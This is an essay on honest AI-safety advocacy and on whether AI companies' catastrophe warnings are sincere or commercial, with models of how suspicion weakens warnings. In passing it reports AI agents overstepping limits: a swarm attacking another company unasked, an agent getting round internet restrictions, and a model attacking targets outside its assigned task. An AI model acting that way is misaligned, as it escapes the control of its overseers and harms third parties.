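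The complaint was fair, because without its beginning and end, a description of a dilemma reads like advice to mislead the public. ClimateSight goes further and takes the full statement as an attack on the culture of sound bites. That reading is generous, because even in full Schneider says that scientists "have to" leave out their doubts, and hoping to be both effective and honest does not help someone who can't be both. Schneider (1988) was more helpful the year before, saying that scientists who try to advance their own view of the world must first admit openly what their values are. Listeners who know those values can allow for them.

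Schneider's scientist is tempted to sound more certain than she is, while an AI advocate facing a sceptic is often tempted to sound less worried. Giving in to either temptation misleads the audience about the speaker's confidence. Schneider also spent years answering for a few sentences about tactics in one interview. His experience suggests that AI safety advocates may have to answer for similar remarks, since they discuss their tactics at length on public websites, where any opponent can copy a paragraph.

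### Four candidate rules

The people in these disputes mostly argue over cases, but their positions suggest four rules. The later three all assume the first.

1. Never assert what you disbelieve.
2. Disclose your main concern when somebody asks.
3. Disclose it unasked.
4. Use only arguments that would survive disclosure.

The first rule prohibits little. It bars an advocate who puts the risk at 80% from calling it unlikely, but Clara could follow the rule for her whole career.

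The second rule is close to the one Jimenez chose for her own ties. It protects listeners who are curious and able to ask, as they are at committee hearings and in most private meetings, but not when they see an advertisement. Even at a hearing, it can be hard to apply. Habryka cites a Senate committee hearing where the chairman asked Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, about apocalyptic risks from AI and when they might arise. Matheny said he didn't know. In the comments on Leahy and Alfour's post, readers argued over whether the question was about the size of the risk or only its timing. None of them knew what Matheny privately thought. If he had no settled view, he answered well, but if he had one and understood the question to be about the risk itself, he broke the second rule without saying anything false.

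A rule that advocates must disclose their main concern without being asked would have changed the dinner that Soares describes, and would rule out what Clara does. The advocate would lose some of her half-hour and perhaps some goodwill. The rule needs a limit, because even Habryka doesn't explain his views to every contractor. A reasonable limit is to require disclosure only to people whose decisions the main concern might affect. That includes the legislator and probably the viewers of a political advertisement, but not the printer who makes the posters.

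Under the fourth rule, the advocate must imagine that her listener learns what worries her most and why she chose this argument, and ask whether he would still consider it a good reason to do what she wants. She does not have to tell him anything about herself. Shulman and Thornley's calculation passes this test because they published it together with their motives. Anna's case for protecting teenagers also passes. Clara's facts about chatbots would pass too, but her request to put audits ahead of age limits would not, because nothing she has told the legislator explains it.

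| Conduct | Never assert what you disbelieve | Disclose when asked | Disclose unasked | Must survive disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues from the listener's estimate and adds her own | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fears extinction, talks only about teenagers | Allowed | Allowed until he asks | Forbidden | Depends on what she asks for |
| Asked what worries her most, says jobs matter a great deal | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
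| Backs a mild bill and says it is nowhere near enough | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Backs the same bill and lets people think it solves the problem | Allowed | Allowed until someone asks | Forbidden | Forbidden if they would have wanted more |

The fourth rule runs into difficulty when listeners are prejudiced. A listener might abandon a sound argument merely because he dislikes effective altruists, and it seems harsh to forbid the argument for that reason. Habryka accepts concealment from people who would respond very unreasonably, as when dissidents hid their views from the Soviet regime or gay people hide their sexuality in a hostile society. But he keeps this exception narrow, so an advocate may not hide something merely because she has considered her listener's objection to it and thinks he is mistaken.

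The advocate is also a poor judge of her own case, since she can always imagine a sympathetic listener. She could check by telling a few legislators what worries her most and seeing whether they still want the bill.

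## The charge that AI companies warn of catastrophe for gain

Advocates who hide their fear of extinction from a legislator don't usually make money if he votes their way, but an AI company might. Critics suspect that the companies don't believe their own warnings, or would give them less loudly if they didn't profit from the fear. This suspicion is easier to test if we specify how a company would profit, because one that wants to impress customers should behave differently from one that wants to shut out rivals.

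### Three ways a warning could pay

Alexander thinks the charge is plainly false, but he usefully divides it into three alleged motives, one of which is advertising. A customer who hears that a model might outwit humanity may conclude that it can handle office work such as invoicing, and an investor may conclude that its maker will be very valuable. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November 2026. At that value, a warning that raised investors' valuation of the company by 1% would add $15 billion, while one that made them nervous enough to lower it by 1% would subtract the same amount.

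Another alleged motive is distraction. When newspapers discuss extinction, they have less room to cover AI's plagiarism and water use, and a company gains if laws on these issues come late or never. Prospect, a British magazine, quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that people who regulate for "a future fantasy" will neglect "the technology in front of us".

The most common version of the charge is regulatory capture, which can take two forms. A company can seek heavy rules, such as a licence that only a few large firms could obtain, or propose light rules to replace stricter ones. Critics often accuse the same company of both, although a company that wants the heaviest possible rules for its rivals will usually have to follow them too.

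| Alleged motive | Where the gain comes from | Conduct it predicts that sincere fear does not |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Sales and share price | Warnings that exaggerate what a model can do, and that fade once fear starts to cost sales |
| Distraction | Late or weak rules on present harms | Silence about jobs, fraud or copyright, and resistance to rules on them |
| Capture through heavy rules | Fewer rivals | Duties that small firms can't meet, and little interest in rules that bind only the leaders |
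| Capture through light rules | Protection from stricter laws | High thresholds for intervention, and a weak national law that overrides state laws |

A company's sincere fear of AI is a less reliable guide to how it would act than critics tend to assume. The company might stop building AI, or it might continue because it expected less careful rivals to build it anyway, and ask governments to slow everyone down together.

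### GPT-2 and Altman's licence

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly, and declined to release the full version. It explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI released a small version at once, followed by larger ones, and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

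Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity with its warnings about GPT-2, and the warnings did attract attention. OpenAI would also soon need money, and it set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But GPT-2 is a poor example of a catastrophe warning, since OpenAI was worried about spam and disinformation, not mass death. OpenAI also gave the full model away before the end of the year, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to profit from scarcity. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked at OpenAI at the time. According to Alexander, he constantly insisted that its work was too dangerous to release, and his faction usually lost to a more commercial one. The commercial faction probably would not have resisted if talk of danger was obviously good for business.

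The next episode looks more like regulatory capture. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Established companies with lawyers can usually get a licence more easily than start-ups can, although Altman said the rules should not burden small companies. A month later, *Time* magazine's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* described documents the magazine had obtained, in which OpenAI urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high risk" under the EU's AI Act. That category carries extra duties, including transparency and human oversight.

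Altman could have held both positions honestly, since someone may think GPT-3 fairly harmless and its successors dangerous, and so want light rules now and strict ones later. But a company that preferred hypothetical rules to imminent ones would have said the same things. OpenAI's later conduct fits this second explanation a little better. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, saying it wanted federal rules instead. Albergotti (2025) reports in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that in 2025 OpenAI warned Californian lawmakers that the milder SB 53 might become the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is a state environmental law from 1970 that has led to long legal battles over new building.

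### Clark, Sacks and SB 53

In October 2025, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark wrote in an essay that "we are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

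Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he replied that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had used facts to explain its few disagreements. He said he would prefer a single federal standard but Washington was slow. He argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, could help the whole industry.

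Much of the quarrel was about SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed that September. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the law requires companies to publish safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. These duties apply only to companies running highly capable models.

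SB 53 is a weak example of regulatory capture that hurts start-ups, because it mainly burdens Anthropic and its largest competitors. A firm that wanted to hurt start-ups would have asked for a lower threshold. But supporting the law wasn't much of a sacrifice for Anthropic either, since the company said that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that Anthropic wrote a safety framework for SB 53 separate from its own policy. He takes this as proof that the company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real".

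In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judges that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is only a technology journalist's impression, though he has spent years listening to companies. He also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are worried but calls the company's mission hypocritical. Shapira argues that Anthropic benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on, and that by building AI it makes building AI look acceptable for everyone.

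### Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only a limited group of organisations access, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". As the head of Anthropic's main competitor, he had a commercial reason to say so.

Part of his charge was testable. If Anthropic had exaggerated to impress customers, outside testers should have found a weaker model than the one it described. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does not sell AI, tested Mythos and found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, which no earlier model had managed. This suggests that Anthropic had not invented the danger, though it does not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended network, because the simulated one had no active defenders.

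An accurate warning can also be good advertising. Calling a model "too powerful for general release" will interest a bank's security department, even if the company says it reluctantly. The tests also concerned hacking, and a model that can break into a network is still far from being able to kill everyone.

Four months later, on 7 August, OpenAI made a similar announcement. It said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September and limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI may have thought such limits sensible for a model that can do serious damage, or it may have seen that they impress people. Tests by the AI Security Institute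 again gave the warning some support. With its cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

Altman's remark in April is hard to maintain as a general principle, because treating Anthropic's restriction of a dangerous model as marketing would mean treating OpenAI's the same way.

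### "Go ahead"

Calls to slow down in September 2026 revived the dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July without anyone asking them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said the second would need government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

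Sacks, who by then chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered the next day in a post. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces it. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, arguing that if Anthropic and OpenAI found their unreleased models frightening, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended so that they could "form a cartel". If they refused to slow down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that he told CBS News that week that it made no sense for Amodei to run such a company if he thought the technology would end humanity.

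It is fair to challenge companies that warn of catastrophe to slow down, but a refusal is weak evidence that they are insincere, because a company whose leaders feared AI might also refuse to slow down alone. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind closed ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped for six months, others might well catch up. Someone who fears AI but thinks his own company is more careful than its competitors would see little safety in pausing.

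Sacks is right, however, that the leading companies could profit from slowing down together. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the price of a given amount and quality of AI work has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If every company slowed down, each model would stay competitive for longer and prices would presumably fall more slowly. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel could promise its members the same, though he probably meant to reassure readers who worry about China or about American business.

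A company that delays unilaterally gives much better evidence of fear than one that asks for a joint delay. Anthropic announced a unilateral delay after selling its shares.

### The share sale

When Amodei published his September essay, reporters already expected Anthropic to begin a share sale, so some critics connected the two. Zeteo, an American news outlet, wrote that many people suspected "cynical, backdoor assurances of AI potency" ahead of the sales that Anthropic and OpenAI were planning. The timing fits the advertising account, but it also fits others, since the essay came two months after the attack by OpenAI's agents and a few days after a resignation at Anthropic had put extinction on front pages. A chief executive who cared only about the share price would also have had some reason to avoid discussing slowing his own product.

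Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 93 of the 335 pages were about risks. SpaceX, which had gone public in June, devoted 38 pages to risks. Anthropic also acknowledged that its safety measures might let competitors without such constraints improve their models faster.

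On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83. It sold 980 million of them, raising a record $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that trading opened the next day at $111.50. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97. The main American indexes hit seven-month lows that day. The same day, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make each system safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

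It is hard to tell from the price whether fear helped. According to Hürriyet Daily News, shareholders were discussing a $2 trillion valuation in mid-August, before the September warnings, but expectations had fallen to around $1.3 trillion by the time of the sale. Anthropic's quarterly sales growth fell from 145% to 45% over the same period, which would explain the drop even if talk of extinction had no effect.

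On 30 November, 11 days after trading began, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done on its own. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from improving its models to safety and alignment. It had also banned the use of each new model for research on its successor's capabilities for the first 14 days after training. Amodei wanted the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement. A company that expected its rivals to ignore a voluntary rule might well choose a short wait for itself and ask for a longer one for everybody.

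After the sale and the second essay, the conservative site Hot Air repeated the charge of capture in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), alleging that Amodei's regulations would depend on evaluators tied to Anthropic by money and friendship. Sacks had said something similar in September about METR, the evaluation group that Amodei named as an example. Such ties are a good reason to want other evaluators as well, but they are not evidence that METR has been lenient with anyone.

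### Fear that is older than the money

Some of the best evidence for sincerity is that Amodei and Altman were discussing the danger of superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so neither can have invented the fear to sell his company's products. Alexander points to a 62-page debate from October 2013 between Amodei, who did not then work in technology, Yudkowsky and others. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

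Amodei's proposed remedy, coordination among AI developers, is nearly as old. On a podcast in 2017, while working mainly on safety at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. The coordination that Sacks calls a cartel therefore resembles what Amodei was asking for years before he had a company whose profits it might protect.

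Early statements are weaker evidence of current beliefs, because people change their minds. Someone who has sincerely feared something since 2013 can also time their warnings for profit. The statements concern only a few founders and don't show why a company's press office approved a particular announcement.

Alexander's other main argument is that experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried. He cites the survey in which half of AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, as well as Bengio and Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. This is strong evidence that an informed person can reach these conclusions without a financial reason. LeCun, who runs an AI company valued at $3 billion, says he isn't worried. That is also awkward for the critics, because if fear were an effective sales pitch, he could gain publicity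 by expressing it.

Alexander goes further and says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have never worked at one. The survey cannot support this, because it reached few people at the leading companies. Even if the two groups matched perfectly, that would show only that the companies' warnings are believable. A company could still repeat a warning that outsiders also give without having considered whether it is true.

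His third argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events since September give this some support, as members of both parties in Congress have proposed taxing AI companies heavily, pausing development of the most advanced models and creating a federal department to oversee AI, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). A company that stirred up public fear to obtain a favourable licence would have run a large risk of getting one of these measures instead. But companies do misjudge such risks, and one might have adopted the plan in the spring without foreseeing how foolish it would look by December.

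### Pauses and postponements

Leaving computers idle costs a company more than issuing a warning, so pauses should be better evidence of sincerity. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

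OpenAI's pauses do not fit the simplest version of the advertising charge, that AI companies talk about danger only to boast. Sacks offers a different commercial explanation. AI companies can be sued for enormous sums if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face attack, he argues, it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. Car manufacturers recall vehicles with faulty brakes for similar reasons. OpenAI's pauses all followed comparable failures, so ordinary prudence could account for them without any concern about catastrophe.

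Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain that way, because Amodei says no security incident or credible suspicion of one caused it. The delay is also nearly a quarter of the six months in which the company's models earn most of their money. But this account comes from the company itself, and the delay followed a share sale that brought in $79.4 billion. It postpones training, which customers do not see, and Anthropic could make up some of the time later. It looks like a modest sacrifice by someone who means what he says, though a company under this much suspicion might also accept a six-week delay to improve its reputation.

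### The pledge, the bill and the lobbyists

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

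The change does not prove that Anthropic's leaders stopped believing in the danger, since someone can fear catastrophe and still think it pointless for one company to pause alone. But it bears on how far their promises can be relied on, because the pledge was meant for a situation in which pausing would be costly, and the company withdrew it as competition grew fiercer. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi points out that he doesn't explain how the company would find this out or why it would then stop. Investors, staff and the public can no longer point to a written rule and have to rely mostly on his word.

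In June, Anthropic CEO Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes the company's subsequent draft bill, which would require testing, public findings and regular independent reviews. The government could block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

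Zeteo reads this threshold as Anthropic's opinion that a model may kill or badly hurt "up to 50 people at a stretch". That reading is unfair, because the threshold governs when the state may block a model, not when its maker may be sued or prosecuted. The figures also resemble those in Californian law. The threshold is consistent with a fear of extinction, since extinction would far exceed it.

Other provisions are harder to reconcile with such a fear. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, even if it found an imminent risk, and that no other agency could act on its own. AI companies could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure,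 outside audits and incident reports. If Amodei really expects that a swarm of agents might soon be able to seize the internet, he should worry about a law that lets officials act only once the danger is imminent and then requires them to go to court.

These clauses look like regulatory capture through light rules. But company lawyers also tend to put such clauses in a first draft, and judicial review protects any firm from politically motivated punishment by the government. In November Amodei asked for a stricter law. He wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum standards, leaving states "free to go further in most areas", and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. thezvi strongly agrees with both points. Either Amodei had changed his mind within weeks, perhaps because of the criticism, or Anthropic's lobbyists had been offering Congress a weaker law than he thought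 necessary.

Lobbying totals are weaker evidence of motive. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but it would have done so whether it wanted to prevent a catastrophe or rig the market. The policies it lobbied for are more informative. In California it spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies that favour data centres. This fits poorly with a wish to slow AI down, although a company that intends to stay at the frontier carefully still needs data centres.

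The bill also provides the best evidence for the distraction charge. The power to block a model would cover only three kinds of danger, so it would not apply to AI-assisted fraud, as Mother Jones points out. Congress could pass another law on fraud, but it might not find the time. Amodei has spoken about nearer harms, however, and in June Anthropic proposed wage insurance and a larger social safety net for people who lose work to AI. Hoes and Gilardi also found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about immediate harms.

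### What fear is worth to a salesman

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe can be sincere and still work as a sales pitch, whether or not the people who give them intend it. He accepts that the risks may be real. The companies need vast investment for a business that has yet to prove itself, and a technology that could cause extinction sounds worth paying for. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf."

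Serazio also reports some evidence that seems to point the other way. He has studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Other advertisements offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. So in advertising, where AI companies control the message, they try to make the technology seem friendly. If they thought fear sold subscriptions, some of them would presumably have used it in their commercials. Investors may respond differently, and a company could reassure households while alarming fund managers. But Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, and more talk of extinction seems unlikely to improve its reputation.

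His argument is therefore convincing about a side effect of the warnings but much less convincing about the motive for them. A warning can raise a company's profile even if its author did not want that, just as a doctor who publishes a frightening discovery may end up with more patients.

### Sincere, but mistaken or convenient

Karpf takes a middle position. He considers Anthropic's researchers sincere but misguided. He is harsher about the people in charge, writing that Altman, Elon Musk and "(yes, even)" Amodei will say whatever suits their immediate interests and drop any promise that becomes inconvenient. He says each has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his company building superintelligence first. The dropped pledge supports what Karpf says about promises. He also claims that such people want industry to regulate itself, or governments to adopt whatever industry leaders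 agree on. That claim fits the September essay better than it fits Amodei's requests for mandatory testing and a government power to block models.

Interest can also shape beliefs that everybody holds sincerely. Suppose 1,000 researchers consider working for a company like Anthropic. Those who think AI is harmless may prefer a company that talks less about danger. Those who think nobody should build it will refuse to join or will later leave, as a few prominent people have. The company ends up with people who think both that AI is very dangerous and that they should build it. None of them has lied or changed their mind, but their agreement is partly a result of who was willing to take the job.

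Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. thezvi worries that candidates may name such practices because they know it will help them fit in, which would give those companies a false idea of how much the practices matter to recruits.

Another possibility is that self-interest distorts people's beliefs after they join. Prospect suggests that the industry has told the story of its own special genius so successfully that it now believes it. If something like this has happened, the most suspicious belief is probably that AI is extremely dangerous, that careful builders can make it safe, and that the most careful builder ought to be in front. This belief is profitable for a company in a way that belief in the danger alone is not, since a company gains little from thinking that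 AI will kill everyone regardless. A company that thinks AI is perfectly safe, meanwhile, has no reason to claim a special role.

This is close to what Amodei believes. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small", that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic can influence the industry more if it leads. He may be right about all this. But many people with nothing to gain support his warnings of danger, and far fewer support his claim that Anthropic should keep building, so a sceptic should look harder at that claim. thezvi would like him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it. His answer would help show whether he rejects a pause because he thinks it is impossible or because he doesn't want one.

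### Observations that fit every account

Much of the evidence in this dispute is equally likely whether a company is frightened, greedy or both. The clearest example is Anthropic's prospectus, which mentions extinction. American law requires a company that sells shares to disclose what might hurt its investors, and lawyers would rather include a remote danger than face a lawsuit for leaving it out. The mention of extinction does not show that Anthropic believes in the danger. It was not an advertisement either, since the company would have had to disclose the danger even if it had hoped nobody would notice.

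Agreement between competitors is also hard to interpret. When Altman endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier, he may have shared the fear, seen the advantage of a truce, or wanted to avoid looking reckless that week. Requests for regulation are similarly ambiguous. A leading AI company would ask for some rules under nearly every account of its motives, so the details of the rules reveal much more about those motives than the request does.

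Even good evidence that a model is dangerous does not establish whether a company is warning of the danger sincerely or for gain. The tests of Mythos showed that Anthropic had described the model's capabilities fairly, but a company warning for gain would also have wanted its claims to be confirmed by testing. Similarly, a worried employee's evident honesty is little evidence of the directors' motives, since they may have different reasons for letting him speak.

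A more informative test would be a law that burdens its supporters. Congress could amend Anthropic's bill so that the government chooses and pays the evaluators, officials can suspend a dangerous model before going to court, and stricter state laws stay in force. After his November essay, Amodei would find it difficult to oppose leaving those state laws in force. He has not committed himself to the other two changes in the same way, and a company mainly interested in light rules would oppose both.

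## How doubt about motives changes the weight of a warning

Most people who hear an AI company's staff warn of catastrophe cannot tell whether the speakers are frightened, greedy or both. Zeteo writes that outsiders can only wonder whether people inside the laboratories are "building an extinction machine or simply engaged in now-routine fraud". Listeners can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a warning should change their beliefs without first settling what the speaker's motives are.

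### A listener who starts at 5%

Suppose a listener thinks the danger has a 5% chance of being real and doesn't know whether the speaker is sincere or strategic. A sincere speaker warns only if the evidence alarms her. She warns 90% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it is not, because harmless things can look alarming. A strategic speaker always warns because she gains from it.

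In a hypothetical set of 2,000 such situations, the danger is real in 100 and absent in 1,900. If every speaker is sincere, the listener hears 90 warnings about real dangers and 380 false alarms, so 90 of the 470 warnings, or 19.1%, are correct. If half the speakers are strategic, the 100 real dangers produce 45 warnings from sincere speakers and 50 from strategic ones. The 1,900 harmless situations produce 190 false alarms from sincere speakers and 950 from strategic ones. In that case, 95 of the 1,235 warnings, or 7.7%, are correct.

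| Chance that the speaker is sincere | Warnings in 100 real dangers | Warnings in 1,900 harmless situations | Listener's credence after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 380 | 19.1% |
| 50% | 95 | 1,140 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 99 | 1,748 | 5.4% |
| 0% | 100 | 1,900 | 5.0% |

Moderate doubt about a speaker's sincerity removes most of a warning's effect. A fully trusted speaker raises the listener's credence by 14 percentage points, but even odds of sincerity reduce that increase by more than 11 points. Critics of the AI companies can therefore greatly weaken the warnings by making insincerity seem as likely as not, without proving it.

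The numbers are invented, but the pattern depends mainly on the assumption that strategic speakers warn whatever the evidence shows. A sincere person can do that too. If she decided years ago that AI will kill everyone, and no test result could change her mind, she will also warn in all 2,000 situations, and the listener will learn as little from her as from a strategic speaker. In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken named two suspicions a listener might have. A listener who suspects reporting bias thinks the speaker won't say what she knows. A listener who suspects knowledge bias thinks the speaker says what she believes but has a one-sided view of the facts.

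The direction of the bias also matters. If strategic speakers always keep quiet because they would lose by warning, every warning comes from a sincere speaker, and the listener should move to 19.1% even if he thinks half of all speakers are strategic. Jacob Coxon made a similar claim when he resigned from Anthropic. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, their public warnings are milder than what they believe.

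Listeners seem to notice when a speaker has nothing to gain. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken found that a speaker who took a position people did not expect from him seemed less biased and changed more minds. In the model, this effect is strongest when somebody who profits from warnings says there is no danger. Only a sincere speaker would say that, so the listener's credence in the danger should fall from 5% to about 0.7%.

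### What exposure should do

Suppose a reporter proves that the speaker was strategic. The speaker would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, so it was never evidence, and the listener should return to his original estimate of 5%. He should not go lower, because her motive is no reason to believe the opposite of what she said.

People who feel deceived often go further and lower their estimate of the risk, and sometimes they are right to. The listener's 5% may already include earlier warnings from the same speaker. If he once trusted her completely and one warning raised his estimate to 5%, he must have started at about 1.2% and should return to that. He may also think that a company with privileged access to its own models and a motive to frighten people would have published something more alarming if it had anything. Because such a company has every reason to look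 for strong evidence, its publishing only weak evidence is a modest sign that no strong evidence exists.

Exposing one campaigner's hidden motives can also reduce trust in her colleagues. If the listener learns that she hid her motives on their advice, he has grounds to doubt them too. His trust in them might fall from near certainty to even odds, and their warnings would then lose most of their force, even though nobody has caught them deceiving anyone. He would be wrong to extend this doubt to researchers who have never met them.

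### Why sceptics suspect the speaker

A warning also changes what the listener thinks of the person who gives it. At even odds, he hears 1,235 warnings, of which only 235 come from sincere speakers. Before she spoke, he thought there was a 50% chance that she was sincere, and afterwards he should think it is 19%. (This is close to the 19.1% in the table only by coincidence.)

The fall is larger for listeners who think the danger unlikely. Someone who initially puts the danger at 0.5%, like the legislator, should end up thinking there is a 17% chance that the speaker is sincere. That chance is 25% for someone who starts at 20%, and 43% for someone who starts at 80%. A sceptic has more reason to attribute the warning to strategy than to a real danger. A legislator who responds to an advocate by asking who pays her may therefore be reasoning correctly from what he believes, though she may feel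 insulted.

But the gap between 17% and 25% is fairly small. Most of the suspicion comes from assuming that half of all speakers would warn regardless. So an advocate who wants the legislator to trust her gains more by showing him that she is not that kind of speaker than by first raising his estimate of the danger. She could tell him about a time when she looked into an alarming claim about AI and decided it was wrong.

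### Cheap talk

Economists call communication cheap talk when sending a message requires no sacrifice and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The more similar their preferences are, the more information the message can carry, assuming they use the most informative way of communicating available to them.

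*Strategic Information Transmission*, a later survey with the same title by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), describes a simple version that fits the advocate's meeting well. The seriousness of a danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The advocate always wants them stricter by a fixed amount, b, and the legislator knows this.

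Suppose b is 0.1. She cannot credibly report the exact danger, because if he believed her number, she would say 0.5 whenever the truth was 0.4. She can convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If she says "low", he sets the rules at 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and if she says "high", he sets them at 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, she wants rules of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she gains nothing by misreporting. If b were 0.02, she could credibly report five levels of danger, and if it were 0.25 or more, she could convey nothing.

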